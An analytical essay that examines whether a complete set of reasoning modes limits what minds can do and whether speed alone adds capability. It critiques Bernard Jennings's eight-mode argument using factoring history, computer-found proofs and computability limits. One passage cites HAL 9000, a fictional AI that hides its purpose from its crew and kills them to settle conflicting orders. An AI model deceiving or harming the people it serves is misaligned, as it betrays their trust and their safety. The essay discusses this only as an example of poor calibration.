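# Fixed reasoning modes, speed and the limits of general intelligence

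## The two questions and the terms they need

People who write about artificial intelligence disagree about whether every intelligent system reasons in the same few basic ways, such as deduction or reinterpreting a problem until it becomes easier. Some hold that there are only a few such ways and that humans already have all of them. On that view, a machine with more speed or memory could do more work than a person but could never be a different kind of mind. Critics reply that a few ways of reasoning can produce endless results, that a system with all of them can still get better at using them, or that enough speed changes what a mind can achieve.

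Suppose two reasoners start on the same problem at nine o'clock on Monday morning. They have the same knowledge, memory and habits of thought, but one runs a thousand times faster. If the slow one needs ten years of unbroken work, the fast one needs about three days and sixteen hours, so it finishes early on Friday, when the slow one has done a thousandth of the work. Both take the same steps in the same order, including the same dead ends, and reach the same answer (assuming that any chance events in their thinking turn out the same way for both). If those steps led nowhere, the fast reasoner would only find that out sooner. All this assumes a problem that needs nothing from outside. The rest of the world does not speed up, so the fast reasoner would wait the equivalent of almost three years for an experiment that takes a day.

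A speed-up, in this strict sense, means the same operations in the same order in less time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a software emulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon (quoted in Milan 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*). Four hours at that rate contain about four and a half years of thinking, but the emulation would write the same thesis that it would have written at normal speed.

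Anthropic already sells something close to a pure speed-up. Its *Fast mode* documentation describes a setting that makes some Claude models produce up to 2.5 times as many tokens (fragments of words) per second, at a higher price. The setting runs the same model, and Anthropic says there is "no change to intelligence or capabilities", though this is not an outside measurement.

The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The ceiling question is whether a complete set of reasoning modes limits what a mind can achieve. The speed question is whether increasing speed alone adds capability.

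The questions of whether there is a ceiling and whether speed helps can be answered in any combination. Noughts and crosses has a ceiling, since a player who knows the right reply to every position cannot improve, and replying faster only ends the game earlier. Chess also has a ceiling, perfect play, but no player is known to have reached it, and a program that examines more positions before its clock runs out will usually play better. Writing has no ceiling, since twenty-six letters set no limit on the books that could exist, but typing faster does not make a book better. Long multiplication has no ceiling either, because ten digits and a few rules handle numbers of any length, but speed does help, as a faster calculator can multiply longer numbers in the same time. So a proof that some list of modes is complete would not settle the speed question, and evidence that faster systems do more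 would not show that they have no ceiling.

### Modes, repertoires and ceilings

A mode is a basic kind of reasoning step or operation, and a repertoire is the whole set of modes that a system can use. The number of modes depends on how finely they are divided, and published counts differ. Jennings, who argues most directly for a ceiling, counts eight. Kelly (2026), in *three modes of cognition*, proposes three: reasoning from knowledge, which he credits to language models; a "world sense" that comes from training on the real world; and continuous memory and learning. Kelly's classes are much broader than single reasoning steps, and he offers them as an interim proposal, so his list does not refute Jennings's, but it does show that a count means little without a rule for telling modes apart.

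"Complete" is also ambiguous. A list of modes is complete as a classification if every piece of reasoning falls under some item on it, and complete as an instruction set if combining the items can produce every result in some stated class. A library catalogue may be complete as a classification, with a shelf mark for every book anyone will ever write, without helping anyone write a book.

A ceiling is a limit on what a system can achieve. That definition is not much use until one says what "can" means.

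### Three senses of "can do"

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Cole (1903) factored 2^67 − 1 by hand in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*. The number is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287.

Anyone who knows long division can do this *in principle*, meaning with unlimited time and paper. One method that needs no insight and cannot fail is to divide by 3, then 5, then 7, and so on through the odd numbers until one leaves no remainder.

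Whether the same person can do it *within a budget* of time, memory or money is a separate question. The person would have to try about 97 million odd numbers before reaching 193,707,721. At one minute per division, which is quick for a 21-digit number, and eight hours a day, every day, this would take about 550 years. A thousandfold speed-up would cut that to about 200 days. The speed-up makes the task possible within a lifetime, though it was already possible in principle. Much of the disagreement over the speed question arises because one side uses "can" to mean "can in principle" and the other uses it to mean "can within a budget".

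Predictions that nobody will ever do something are often about limits on time and effort. In 1874 the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons predicted that nobody but him would ever know the factors of 8,616,460,799. Lehmer factored it in 1903, as Rich recounts in *History of Factoring*.

Finally, a system can do something *reliably* if it succeeds in most attempts. Long calculations by hand are unreliable. Cole pointed out errors in papers by a predecessor, Paul Seelhoff, and called Seelhoff's proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime "hardly satisfactory". Another calculator, Hudelot, had spent 54 hours confirming that result in 1887, according to shreevatsa's *How Cole factored 2^67*.

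A much larger factorization makes the difference between one success and reliable success easy to measure. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* describes how Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored it in 1994. Their method ended with 205 candidate solutions. Each had only an even chance of giving the factors, but the chance that all 205 would fail was negligible, provided that the calculation behind them contained no error. One wrong bit at that stage could have made the whole computation worthless, so the team planted 268 known false solutions in the data, to turn up at regular intervals as a check. The first three candidates gave only the useless result that the number equals one times itself, and the fourth worked.

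### What "more compute" mixes together

"Compute" is jargon for computing power and its use. Buying more of it can provide speed, memory, extra copies of a system, or a longer run. Training a model with more compute can also add knowledge, and people sometimes credit compute with gains that came from a better method. The list of machine advantages in Bostrom's book, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, separates most of these, with entries for component speed, storage, the ability to make copies, shared memories and new algorithms.

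The two factoring projects show why terms such as speed and memory should be kept separate. The elliptic curve method, which Atkins and colleagues discuss, hardly uses a computer's main memory, so a processor ten times faster finishes in a tenth of the time. The quadratic sieve, which they used, spends most of its time fetching data from memory, so a faster processor helps less. They estimated that the job would have taken a Sun 3/50 workstation about 1,100 years and a Sparc 10 about 120. The Sparc's processor had a rating 23 times higher, but it would have done the job only about nine times faster.

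A larger working memory may also help a mind in a way that speed does not. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once. Bostrom suggests that a machine that could hold more might immediately grasp relationships that people have to work out step by step.

More copies help as much as more speed when the work divides into independent parts. The search stage of the 1994 project could be divided this way, so about 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines were able to collect most of the data in under 220 days. The final calculation could not begin until that data had been collected, and Atkins and colleagues ran it in 45 hours on one large parallel computer.

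Other work can hardly be divided among people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. The guide concludes that a fast system can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. It then raises an exception, that groups bring together people who know different things. Ten identical copies would not have this advantage, because they would all know the same things.

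Knowledge greatly shortened Cole's search. He knew that every factor of 2^67 − 1 must leave a remainder of either 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608. Only two numbers in every 1,608 pass that test, whereas 804 are odd, so this one fact makes the search about 400 times shorter. At a minute per division, that cuts the 550 years to about 500 eight-hour days without making any division faster.

This was not enough, so Cole applied further tests, each of which halved the number of possible factors. He sifted the first sixteen million numbers this way and found nothing, because the smaller factor was about twelve times larger than that. He then looked for a way to write the number as one square minus another, x² − y², because this always splits into (x − y) times (x + y). Each test now cut the possibilities to about a quarter instead of a half, so ten tests would leave about one candidate in a million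 rather than one in a thousand. He soon found x = 381,015,982,504, which gave him the factors. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), when he was asked in 1911 how long it had all taken, he answered "three years of Sundays".

Better methods can save more time than any plausible gain in speed. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, estimated that an imaginary, extremely fast machine would take 40 quadrillion years to factor a 125-digit number of the hardest kind. Atkins and colleagues calculated that the same machine, running the elliptic curve method, would have a fair chance of factoring the 129-digit number in two months. That is 240 quadrillion times faster, a gain "due solely to improved factoring methods". This figure compares two estimates, and Atkins and colleagues suspected that Rivest's was ten times too high. If so, the method is still 24 quadrillion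 times faster, a far larger gain than a thousandfold speed-up.

### Three forms of superintelligence, and who holds what

Bostrom's vocabulary is now standard in the debate. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. This last definition depends heavily on the word "qualitatively", which *Superintelligence 5* explains as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. That leaves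 open whether humans could do them in principle.

Jennings thinks his eight modes cover all of intelligence, so a machine can be better equipped than a person but cannot be a higher kind of mind. The physicist David Deutsch also thinks people already have what matters, because he sees them as universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Bostrom rejects any ceiling at the human level and thinks a mind can exceed ours in quality. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also expects machines to have large advantages. It estimates that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than people even if simulating one neuron firing took a thousand transistor operations, though it does not present the thousand as a prediction. The novelist and mathematician Vernor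 Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough, and asked what a dog's mind would gain from running very fast. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale on which people usually rank minds. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others.

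## The argument that eight modes exhaust intelligence

Bernard Jennings bases his ceiling on a definition of intelligence. He thinks people who predict "superintelligence" confuse two kinds of system. One reasons as people do, but with more speed, memory or knowledge. The other reasons in ways no person could match, even with unlimited time. Jennings thinks the first already exists and the second never will. He calls the first "super-equipped intelligence" and wants that term to replace "superintelligence".

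His argument, which dates from 2026, has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint.
2. There are exactly eight ways to do this, which he calls modes.
3. Speed, memory, extra copies and self-improvement help a system to use its modes better or more widely, but they never add a ninth.
4. A higher kind of mind would need a mode that people lack.
5. So no machine can be a higher kind of mind, and "superintelligence" is only a name for better equipment.

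The fourth step assumes that people already have all eight modes. Jennings does not state this assumption outright, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

By "incoherence" he means that what a system has to deal with does not fit together, because information is missing, resources are short or demands conflict. He also describes systems as well or badly "calibrated", which seems to refer to how well they choose and apply their modes. His example of bad calibration is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to make the mission succeed and to hide its purpose from the crew. HAL resolves the conflict by killing the crew. Jennings thinks HAL had ordinary intelligence but terrible calibration, and that it also controlled the life support. He expects the dangers of real AI to come from similarly familiar faults that do damage at great speed and scale.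 He thinks engineers can study and fix such faults, whereas talk of incomprehensible minds makes people fatalistic.

Jennings published the paper himself on Zenodo, an open repository that does not review submissions. The paper is part of a larger framework, Coherence Resolution Modes, which he has also applied to mental health. He says the framework is not yet a validated clinical tool. Nobody else appears to have tested it, either in the clinic or as a theory of intelligence, so the paper's argument has to be judged on its reasoning alone.

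### Twelve pairs and eight modes

Jennings says in his abstract that the eight modes arise from "three constraint types and four resolution mechanisms". The constraints are resource, informational and structural. The mechanisms are reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation. On an ordinary reading of these words, a student with too little time to revise faces a resource constraint. She can move hours from history to physics, which is reallocation, or decide that a pass in history is enough, which is reinterpretation.

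Jennings says that a dimensional analysis of three constraints and four mechanisms produces exactly eight modes, "not seven, not nine". Pairing each constraint with each mechanism gives twelve pairs, and Jennings does not explain in the abstract how twelve becomes eight.

Some of the pairs may be impossible. He then needs a rule that excludes exactly four of them, because there are 495 ways to pick eight pairs out of twelve and he has to specify which eight he means. Some of the pairs may instead be the same. Restructuring and reorganisation sound alike, but merging them leaves nine pairs. Dropping one constraint type would leave eight, but then there would be only two constraint types. The modes may also not be pairs at all, in which case the multiplication does not matter, but he needs another argument that the list is complete.

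Jennings's argument would work as well with twelve modes, or fifty, as with eight, provided that the list were complete and people had every mode on it. The derivation matters because it is his only reason for thinking that the list is complete.

Even a perfect derivation from the grid would show only that no combination of the listed constraints and mechanisms is missing. Showing that there are only three kinds of constraint and only four mechanisms needs a separate argument. Similarly, four suits and thirteen ranks allow exactly fifty-two combinations, but most packs of playing cards also contain jokers, which have neither suit nor rank.

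### What could count as a ninth mode

Jennings expects people to object that he has missed a mode. He admits the framework could be wrong, but he puts the burden of proof on those who believe in a higher kind of mind. He asks them to describe a way of resolving incoherence that is not one of his four mechanisms applied to one of his three constraints. He says he cannot conceive of one, and he does not consider "it might exist" much of an argument.

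That is a reasonable thing to ask of someone who claims that a ninth mode exists, but a person can doubt Jennings without claiming that. Jennings makes a strong claim when he says there are exactly eight modes, and he needs to give a reason for it. His failure to imagine a ninth is a weak reason, because he would fail if there were none and would probably also fail if there were one beyond human minds. The failure is still some evidence, since people can often describe abilities they lack, such as a bat's sonar.

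Gathering information is also a candidate for a ninth mode. A doctor who cannot decide between two diagnoses orders a blood test. She learns a new fact, apparently without moving resources around, taking a new view of the symptoms or rearranging anything. Jennings could reply that a blood test is an action and not a piece of reasoning, but his account of intelligence covers behaviour as well as thought. He could also reply that she reallocated time and money to getting information. But then anything that takes time or money would count as reallocation, and the list would be complete as a classification only because nothing could count as a ninth mode.

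Jennings's later work suggests that he would settle such cases from inside the framework. In a paper on non-verbal autistic people who insist strongly on sameness, he chose which part of his framework fits the condition "on CRM-internal grounds" (CRM is Coherence Resolution Mode). He says that anyone can compare the result with other theories afterwards, but that the comparison plays no part in the choice. Committing to an answer before looking at other people's can be good practice because it makes fudging harder, but it tests a theory only if a bad mismatch would count against it.

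In a fairer test, Jennings would write down in advance how to recognise each mode. Several people with no stake in the theory would then independently sort a few hundred recorded pieces of reasoning from proofs, medical cases, games and repairs. If they mostly agreed and had nothing left over, the list would look like a real classification. If they kept finding the same kind of reasoning that fitted none of the modes, it would be a good candidate for a ninth.

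To establish a limit on ability, Jennings would still have to show that adding the new operation never lets a system solve a problem it could not already solve with its eight modes and unlimited time.

### What the ceiling limits

Even if Jennings is right that there is no ninth mode, his ceiling is a strange one, because a ceiling normally limits outcomes. He grants that more computing power "changes which outcomes can be reached" and denies only that it changes the operations a system uses to reach them.

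He concedes almost everything about what is possible with limited resources, saying that a large enough system might search whole spaces of solutions that no biological mind could ever cover. But he thinks people and machines can do the same things in principle. That equality would not show whether eight modes are enough to prove every provable theorem, only that people and machines could prove the same ones.

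Jennings does think there is a limit to how well a system can reason. An optimally calibrated system would always use the right mode in the right way, and more hardware could not improve its judgement. He says that current systems have certainly not reached this limit and that reaching it might be extremely difficult. Perfect play is a similar limit in chess, but neither that limit nor the fact that a chess program makes only legal moves helps someone who is losing to the program.

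Calibration also depends on equipment more than the argument allows. Cole was right not to factor 2^67 − 1 by dividing it by every odd number in turn. But a computer that does a hundred million divisions a second would finish that way in about a second, and copying his cleverer search would waste effort. So a change of speed alone can change which method of reasoning is best. If Jennings replies that "optimal" means optimal for a given set of equipment, then each speed has its own ceiling, and faster systems have higher ones.

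Calibration also poses a problem for Jennings's conclusion that the "super" lies in the equipment and not in the intelligence, because calibration is not equipment. Two people with equally quick minds and equally good memories can differ greatly in judgement, and by Jennings's definition the one who resolves problems better is more intelligent. A machine better calibrated than any person would therefore be superior in intelligence itself. Jennings can still say that it would be the same kind of mind, because it would have the same modes. However, Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence does not mention modes, so a very well calibrated machine might meet it. Jennings and Bostrom disagree less about what machines could do than about whether step 4 is the right test for a higher kind of mind.

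### Self-improvement, steam and merged copies

Jennings argues that even a system that can improve its own intelligence could not discover a ninth mode, though he describes this as the trickier case. If intelligence consists of using the eight modes, he reasons, then improving it means calibrating them better. A self-improving system could therefore approach the ceiling sooner than anyone expected, which he regards as a serious practical concern, but it could not exceed it.

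This only repeats step 2, so it gives someone who doubts that there are exactly eight modes no new reason to believe it. The concession matters more than the answer, because if people are far below optimal calibration, a system that closed the gap would reason better than any of them without exceeding the ceiling. This doesn't show that real systems could improve themselves that much.

Another objection is that a large enough difference in speed becomes a difference in kind, as when water turns to steam. Jennings replies that steam obeys the same thermodynamic laws as water, so heating produces new behaviour but no new physics. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, points out that neurons fire 100 to 200 times a second while silicon runs at billions of cycles a second. Jennings accepts these figures but compares the gap to that between a bicycle and a dragster, which both move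 on wheels, and concludes that faster hardware is not different in kind.

His reply is correct about the physics. But people who call steam a different kind of thing from water mean that it behaves differently, not that it breaks the laws of thermodynamics, and behaviour is what matters to anyone who has to deal with it. A dragster and a bicycle are both wheeled vehicles, but only the bicycle can be pedalled, so whether they are the same kind of thing depends on the category used. Jennings has to show that his modes are the right category for comparing minds, and the analogy assumes that they are.

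Jennings's choice of category creates a problem when it is applied to animals. A mouse also has to cope with missing information, scarce resources and conflicting demands. If it uses all eight modes to do so, then people differ from mice only in being better equipped, and better equipment alone can produce a very large gap between minds. If it has fewer than eight, then minds can differ in their modes, and Jennings needs evidence that people have the full set.

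He also considers digital copies that instantly share everything they learn, which people cannot do. He accepts that this matters in practice, but says the copies would use the same eight modes and that people also pool knowledge, only more slowly and less easily.

Some of that friction may also keep people from noticing connections. When a chemist and a historian work on a problem together, each can tell the other only what seems relevant. They may miss a connection between two facts because each knows only one of them and doesn't think to mention it. If one copy of a system had learned chemistry and another had learned history, merging them would put both facts in one memory. This does not refute Jennings about what is possible in principle, because with unlimited time the chemist and the historian could tell each other everything. It does show that merging can help a system notice connections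 as well as save time.

### The explainability test

Jennings tests any claim of superior intelligence by asking whether the machine could, in principle, explain its output to a person with enough time and background. If it could not, he would not call the output superior and might call it noise. He says that a mathematician whose proof no other mathematician can follow has failed to communicate a proof. In support, he points out that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner, given enough time.

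That may be true when people teach people, but it does not show what would happen if the teacher had a different kind of mind, which is the possibility in dispute. A dog, for example, would not learn algebra from a person even if it had more time.

Computers have also produced proofs far too long for anyone to read. The best-known example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. The best earlier attempt had coloured the numbers up to 7,664. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so the answer is no.

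The team could not try every colouring, because the number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has 2,356 digits. Instead, they wrote two conditions for each triple, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. A number that appears in only one triple can always take whichever colour that triple needs, so they could drop the triple, which often left another number in only one triple. Repeating this step reduced the list from 18,944 conditions to 14,672. Because the two colours are interchangeable, the team could also give the number 2,520 a colour at the start without losing any solutions.

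Next, they split the problem into a million cases, then split those into billions. A SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of true-or-false conditions, worked through them. Within each case, some colours follow from others. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, then 5 must be blue. If a chain of these forced choices makes a number both red and blue, the case is impossible. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

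The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. A person reading a thousand characters a minute without stopping would need about 380,000 years to read it. A reader ten thousand times faster, like the brain emulation in Bostrom's example, would need about 38 years. Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

Whether the proof passes Jennings's test depends on what he means by "explain". If explaining a proof means showing someone that each step follows, this proof passes, because a person could check most of the steps after a short lesson and the test allows as much time as necessary. On that reading, it is hard to think of a valid proof that would fail. If explaining means giving insight into why the colouring breaks down at 7,825 and not at some other number, a reader might check every line and still lack that insight.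 In that case the proof would fail, and Jennings would have to classify a correct answer to an old problem as noise.

Other programs have confirmed that the proof is correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a formally verified proof checker went through a reconstructed version of it. The checker took twelve minutes to confirm that the million cases cover every possibility, then 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each case is impossible. The result then depends only on whether the original list of true-or-false statements describes the problem correctly. That list is short enough for people to check, so they can understand why they should trust the result without being able to read the proof.

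Heule thinks this is enough. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), he argues that most mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust. *The science of brute force* responds to critics who doubted that the triples proof had any "meaning" by arguing that such methods are useful in safety and verification. An engineer who wants to know that no combination of signals will make a braking system fail has good reason to want a proof, even if no one can read it.

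Jennings can fairly reply that the solver combined very simple steps, using a method that people designed and can explain in a few pages. This looks like super-equipped reasoning, with enormous resources but no new mode. Explanations can also improve after a result is known. In *Brute trust*, Heule (2018) worked on the problem of colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. He started with a network of points that needs at least five colours and used proof-checking tools to shrink it to 553 points. He says the smaller network is still hard for people to comprehend, but is a step towards understanding why four colours are not enough.

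The triples proof shows that a result can be correct and useful without being easy to explain, but it does not refute the claim that there are only eight modes.

Explaining an answer is also different from finding it. The colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 is a list of reds and blues that Heule and colleagues say takes a second to check. Anyone can understand what the list is and why it works, yet nobody had found one before. Cole's factors also took him years to find, but a person can check them in minutes. A machine could pass Jennings's test every time by explaining each of its answers clearly, and still find answers that no person would ever have found.

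## What a complete set of operations does and does not limit

A complete list of reasoning modes may or may not limit minds, depending on whether it is complete as a classification or as an instruction set. A classification is easy to complete, because anyone can choose headings broad enough to cover everything.

### Lists that sort reasoning

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, and in 1878 he illustrated the difference with a bag of beans. Someone who knows that all the beans in the bag are white, and that a particular handful came from the bag, can deduce that the handful is white. Someone who draws several handfuls from the bag and finds only white beans may conclude by induction that all the beans in it are white. Abduction is a guess at an explanation, as when someone finds white beans on a table, next to a bag that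 holds only white beans, and guesses that they came from the bag.

These arguments all use the same three statements, about the bag, the beans' origin and their colour, and each infers one from the other two. The list is complete for arguments of this form because there is nothing else to infer. Other reasoning fits the list less easily. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it helped a similar patient last week has not used a general rule, though one could say that she formed a rule by induction and applied it by deduction. Even a list with only "deduction" and "everything else" would cover all reasoning, because a conclusion either follows with certainty or does not.

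The list of reasoning modes is complete, but it doesn't limit how hard a problem a reasoner can solve or how quickly. A child who works out which brother ate the last biscuit uses deduction, as does a mathematician who proves a theorem. A machine that proved all the theorems of the next century in an afternoon would also be using deduction.

Researchers who measure AI systems also need lists, but they claim much less for them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, each worth 10%, and call their conception of intelligence "not exhaustive". Deduction and induction appear only as two of the five parts of one ability, on-the-spot reasoning, and abduction is not named.

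The number ten depends on choices that could have been made differently. Hendrycks and colleagues started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one standard table in that tradition has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six, mostly sensory and physical ones. They also split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combined two kinds of speed into one. They would have had eleven abilities if they had only split memory, or nine if they had only combined the kinds of speed.

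In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) drew up another list of ten for Google DeepMind. It has eight building blocks, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and two faculties that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. They intended the list as a practical framework, not a definitive account of cognition. They think AI systems will probably turn out to have cognitive processes that people lack, though they have not shown this, and Jennings expects the opposite.

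The two lists treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an ability, so making a system faster could raise its AGI score by several points without changing any of its answers. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out because it depends partly on how a system thinks and partly on hardware and networks, though they recommend measuring it separately.

### Why there may be no ladder

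Hendrycks and colleagues added up scores in ten areas, giving GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%. Both models, which newer ones have since replaced, scored zero for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

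Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no formula could settle how generally intelligent a system is. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and they see no neutral way to count the goals and environments or to decide how much each matters. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible one might give a very different score.

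Kelly makes a similar case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He says a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody would place squirrels above people. He expects engineers to invent modes of thinking that don't exist in nature, just as they invented aircraft with propellers and fixed wings although birds flap. But Kelly defines a mode more broadly than Jennings does. He counts a search engine's memory of six billion web pages as a type of thinking that people cannot do, whereas Jennings would call it better equipment. They could therefore disagree about whether a machine has a new mode even if they agreed about everything it does.

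The case against ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence is strong when each mind is better at some tasks and worse at others. It does not rule out a machine that beats people at every task, because we could rank that machine above people without deciding how much each task counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely for other reasons, mainly that AI's architecture is so different from ours.

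### Sets that build things

A computer circuit gives the simplest example of a complete instruction set. Its parts, called gates, take in signals that are each 0 or 1 and give out one signal. A NAND gate gives 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. An XOR gate gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The two behave quite differently, but four NAND gates can do the work of an XOR gate. Call the inputs A and B:

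1. Feed A and B into a NAND gate, and call its output C.
2. Feed A and C into another, and call its output D.
3. Feed B and C into another, and call its output E.
4. Feed D and E into the last gate, whose output is the answer.

| A | B | C | D | E | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D is 0 only when A is 1 and B is 0, and E is 0 only when B is 1 and A is 0. The last gate gives 1 whenever D or E is 0, which is exactly when one of A and B is 1 and the other is 0.

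NAND gates alone can also build every other table of this kind. A NAND gate with the same signal on both inputs turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which makes it a NOT gate. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND, and a NAND whose inputs first pass through NOTs gives OR. A circuit for any table can then use one AND for each row whose answer is 1, with NOTs on the inputs that are 0 in that row, and ORs to join the results. There are 16 possible tables for two inputs, more than four billion for five, and about 18 quintillion for six.

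A longer list of operations may still be incomplete. An engineer cannot build XOR from AND and OR gates alone, however many there are and however fast they run. Changing an input of an AND or OR gate from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0, so the same is true of any circuit made only of these gates. But XOR's output must change from 1 to 0 when its inputs change from 1 and 0 to 1 and 1. Adding NOT removes this limit. If people lacked a reasoning mode in the way these circuits lack NOT, a machine that had it could solve problems that people could not solve in any amount of time.

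Each of these circuits handles a fixed number of inputs. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine without this restriction. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, if the machine is in state 5 and reads a 1, a rule might have it write a 0, move one square left and go to state 8. Because the table is finite, someone can write it as a string of symbols on another machine's tape.

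A universal Turing machine imitates another Turing machine by following a description of that machine's rules. It finds the rule for the imitated machine's current state and symbol, makes the required change on its copy of that machine's tape, records the new state and repeats. It can therefore carry out any procedure that any Turing machine can, using one fixed table of its own rules. As far as anyone knows, that includes everything a person could work out by following exact rules.

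A finite set of operations can produce unlimited results, even if the set is small. But Kelly points out that universal machines are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. In practice, a machine that imitates another may be far too slow to be useful.

### The ceilings that exist

Turing also found a task that no such machine can perform, which is to determine correctly, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose a programmer has a program, H, that can do this. She can then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite. If H predicts that the program stops, D loops for ever, and if H predicts that it runs for ever, D stops.

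Now she gives D its own text. If H predicts that D stops, D loops, and if H predicts that D loops, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

H would still fail on D however many modes it used and however fast it ran. Adding a new mode that a computer could carry out would not help, because the result would still be a program. The new mode would have to do something no computer can do, and even then, by the same argument, no machine with that mode could decide which machines with it stop. Repeating the argument produces a series of ever harder unsolvable problems, which mathematicians call the arithmetical hierarchy.

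This limit rules out a single method that works for all programs, but still allows an answer about any particular one. For example, the busy beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps a Turing machine of a given size can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. Researchers had long known of a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine that stops runs longer. For six states, the record by 2012 was already more than 10^2,879 steps.

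These maximum running times grow faster than any computable formula. If a computable formula gave an upper limit for them, anyone could solve the halting problem by running a program for that many steps and checking whether it had stopped. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann concluded in 2012 that even a superintelligence whose computing power grew exponentially could not keep up with the number of steps such a problem requires.

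### Where minds might stand under the ceilings

Wiedermann asked where human and machine minds stand in relation to these limits. He assumed that thinking is computation, and that a mind takes in an endless stream of input, can change its own structure and faces no final deadline. His model is an endless sequence of finite machines, each inheriting something from the one before it. The model is more powerful than an ordinary computer because the sequence need not be one that an algorithm could generate.

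This is easier to see in an equivalent model, a Turing machine that receives "advice" as it runs. The advice is a string of symbols that depends only on how much input has arrived so far. With the right advice, the machine can solve the halting problem. For each program length, the advice specifies the program that runs longest before stopping. The machine measures that program's running time, and any other program of the same length that runs longer will never stop.

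Longer advice allows the machine to solve more problems, so Wiedermann obtained hierarchies of cognitive systems with infinitely many levels above the human one. A system at a higher level solves strictly more problems than one below it, but the two can work by the same basic operations and differ only in the information they receive. This counts against the view that a higher kind of mind needs a new mode of reasoning.

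Nobody knows where the advice could come from. The proof shows that the right strings exist but gives no way to find them. Wiedermann concluded that machines would solve only the kinds of problems that people can solve in principle, but much faster and more reliably. He also suggested that human-level intelligence lies no higher than the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy. This thesis is unproven, and it treats human thinking as a process that could go on forever.

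*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) sets a different kind of upper bound. Bennett thinks a system is more intelligent the fewer examples it needs to learn a rule that also works in new cases. Suppose someone learning chess sees a bishop move three squares diagonally in one game and five in another. The rules "bishops move three or five squares diagonally" and "bishops move diagonally" both fit what she has seen. The second rule allows more, so Bennett calls it "weaker", and he argues that the weakest rule that fits is the most likely to work in new cases.

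A system can form rules only about distinctions it can make, and these depend on its hardware and body. Bennett calls the set of these distinctions the system's vocabulary. The most intelligent possible system would have the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct rule for its task, and would choose that rule.

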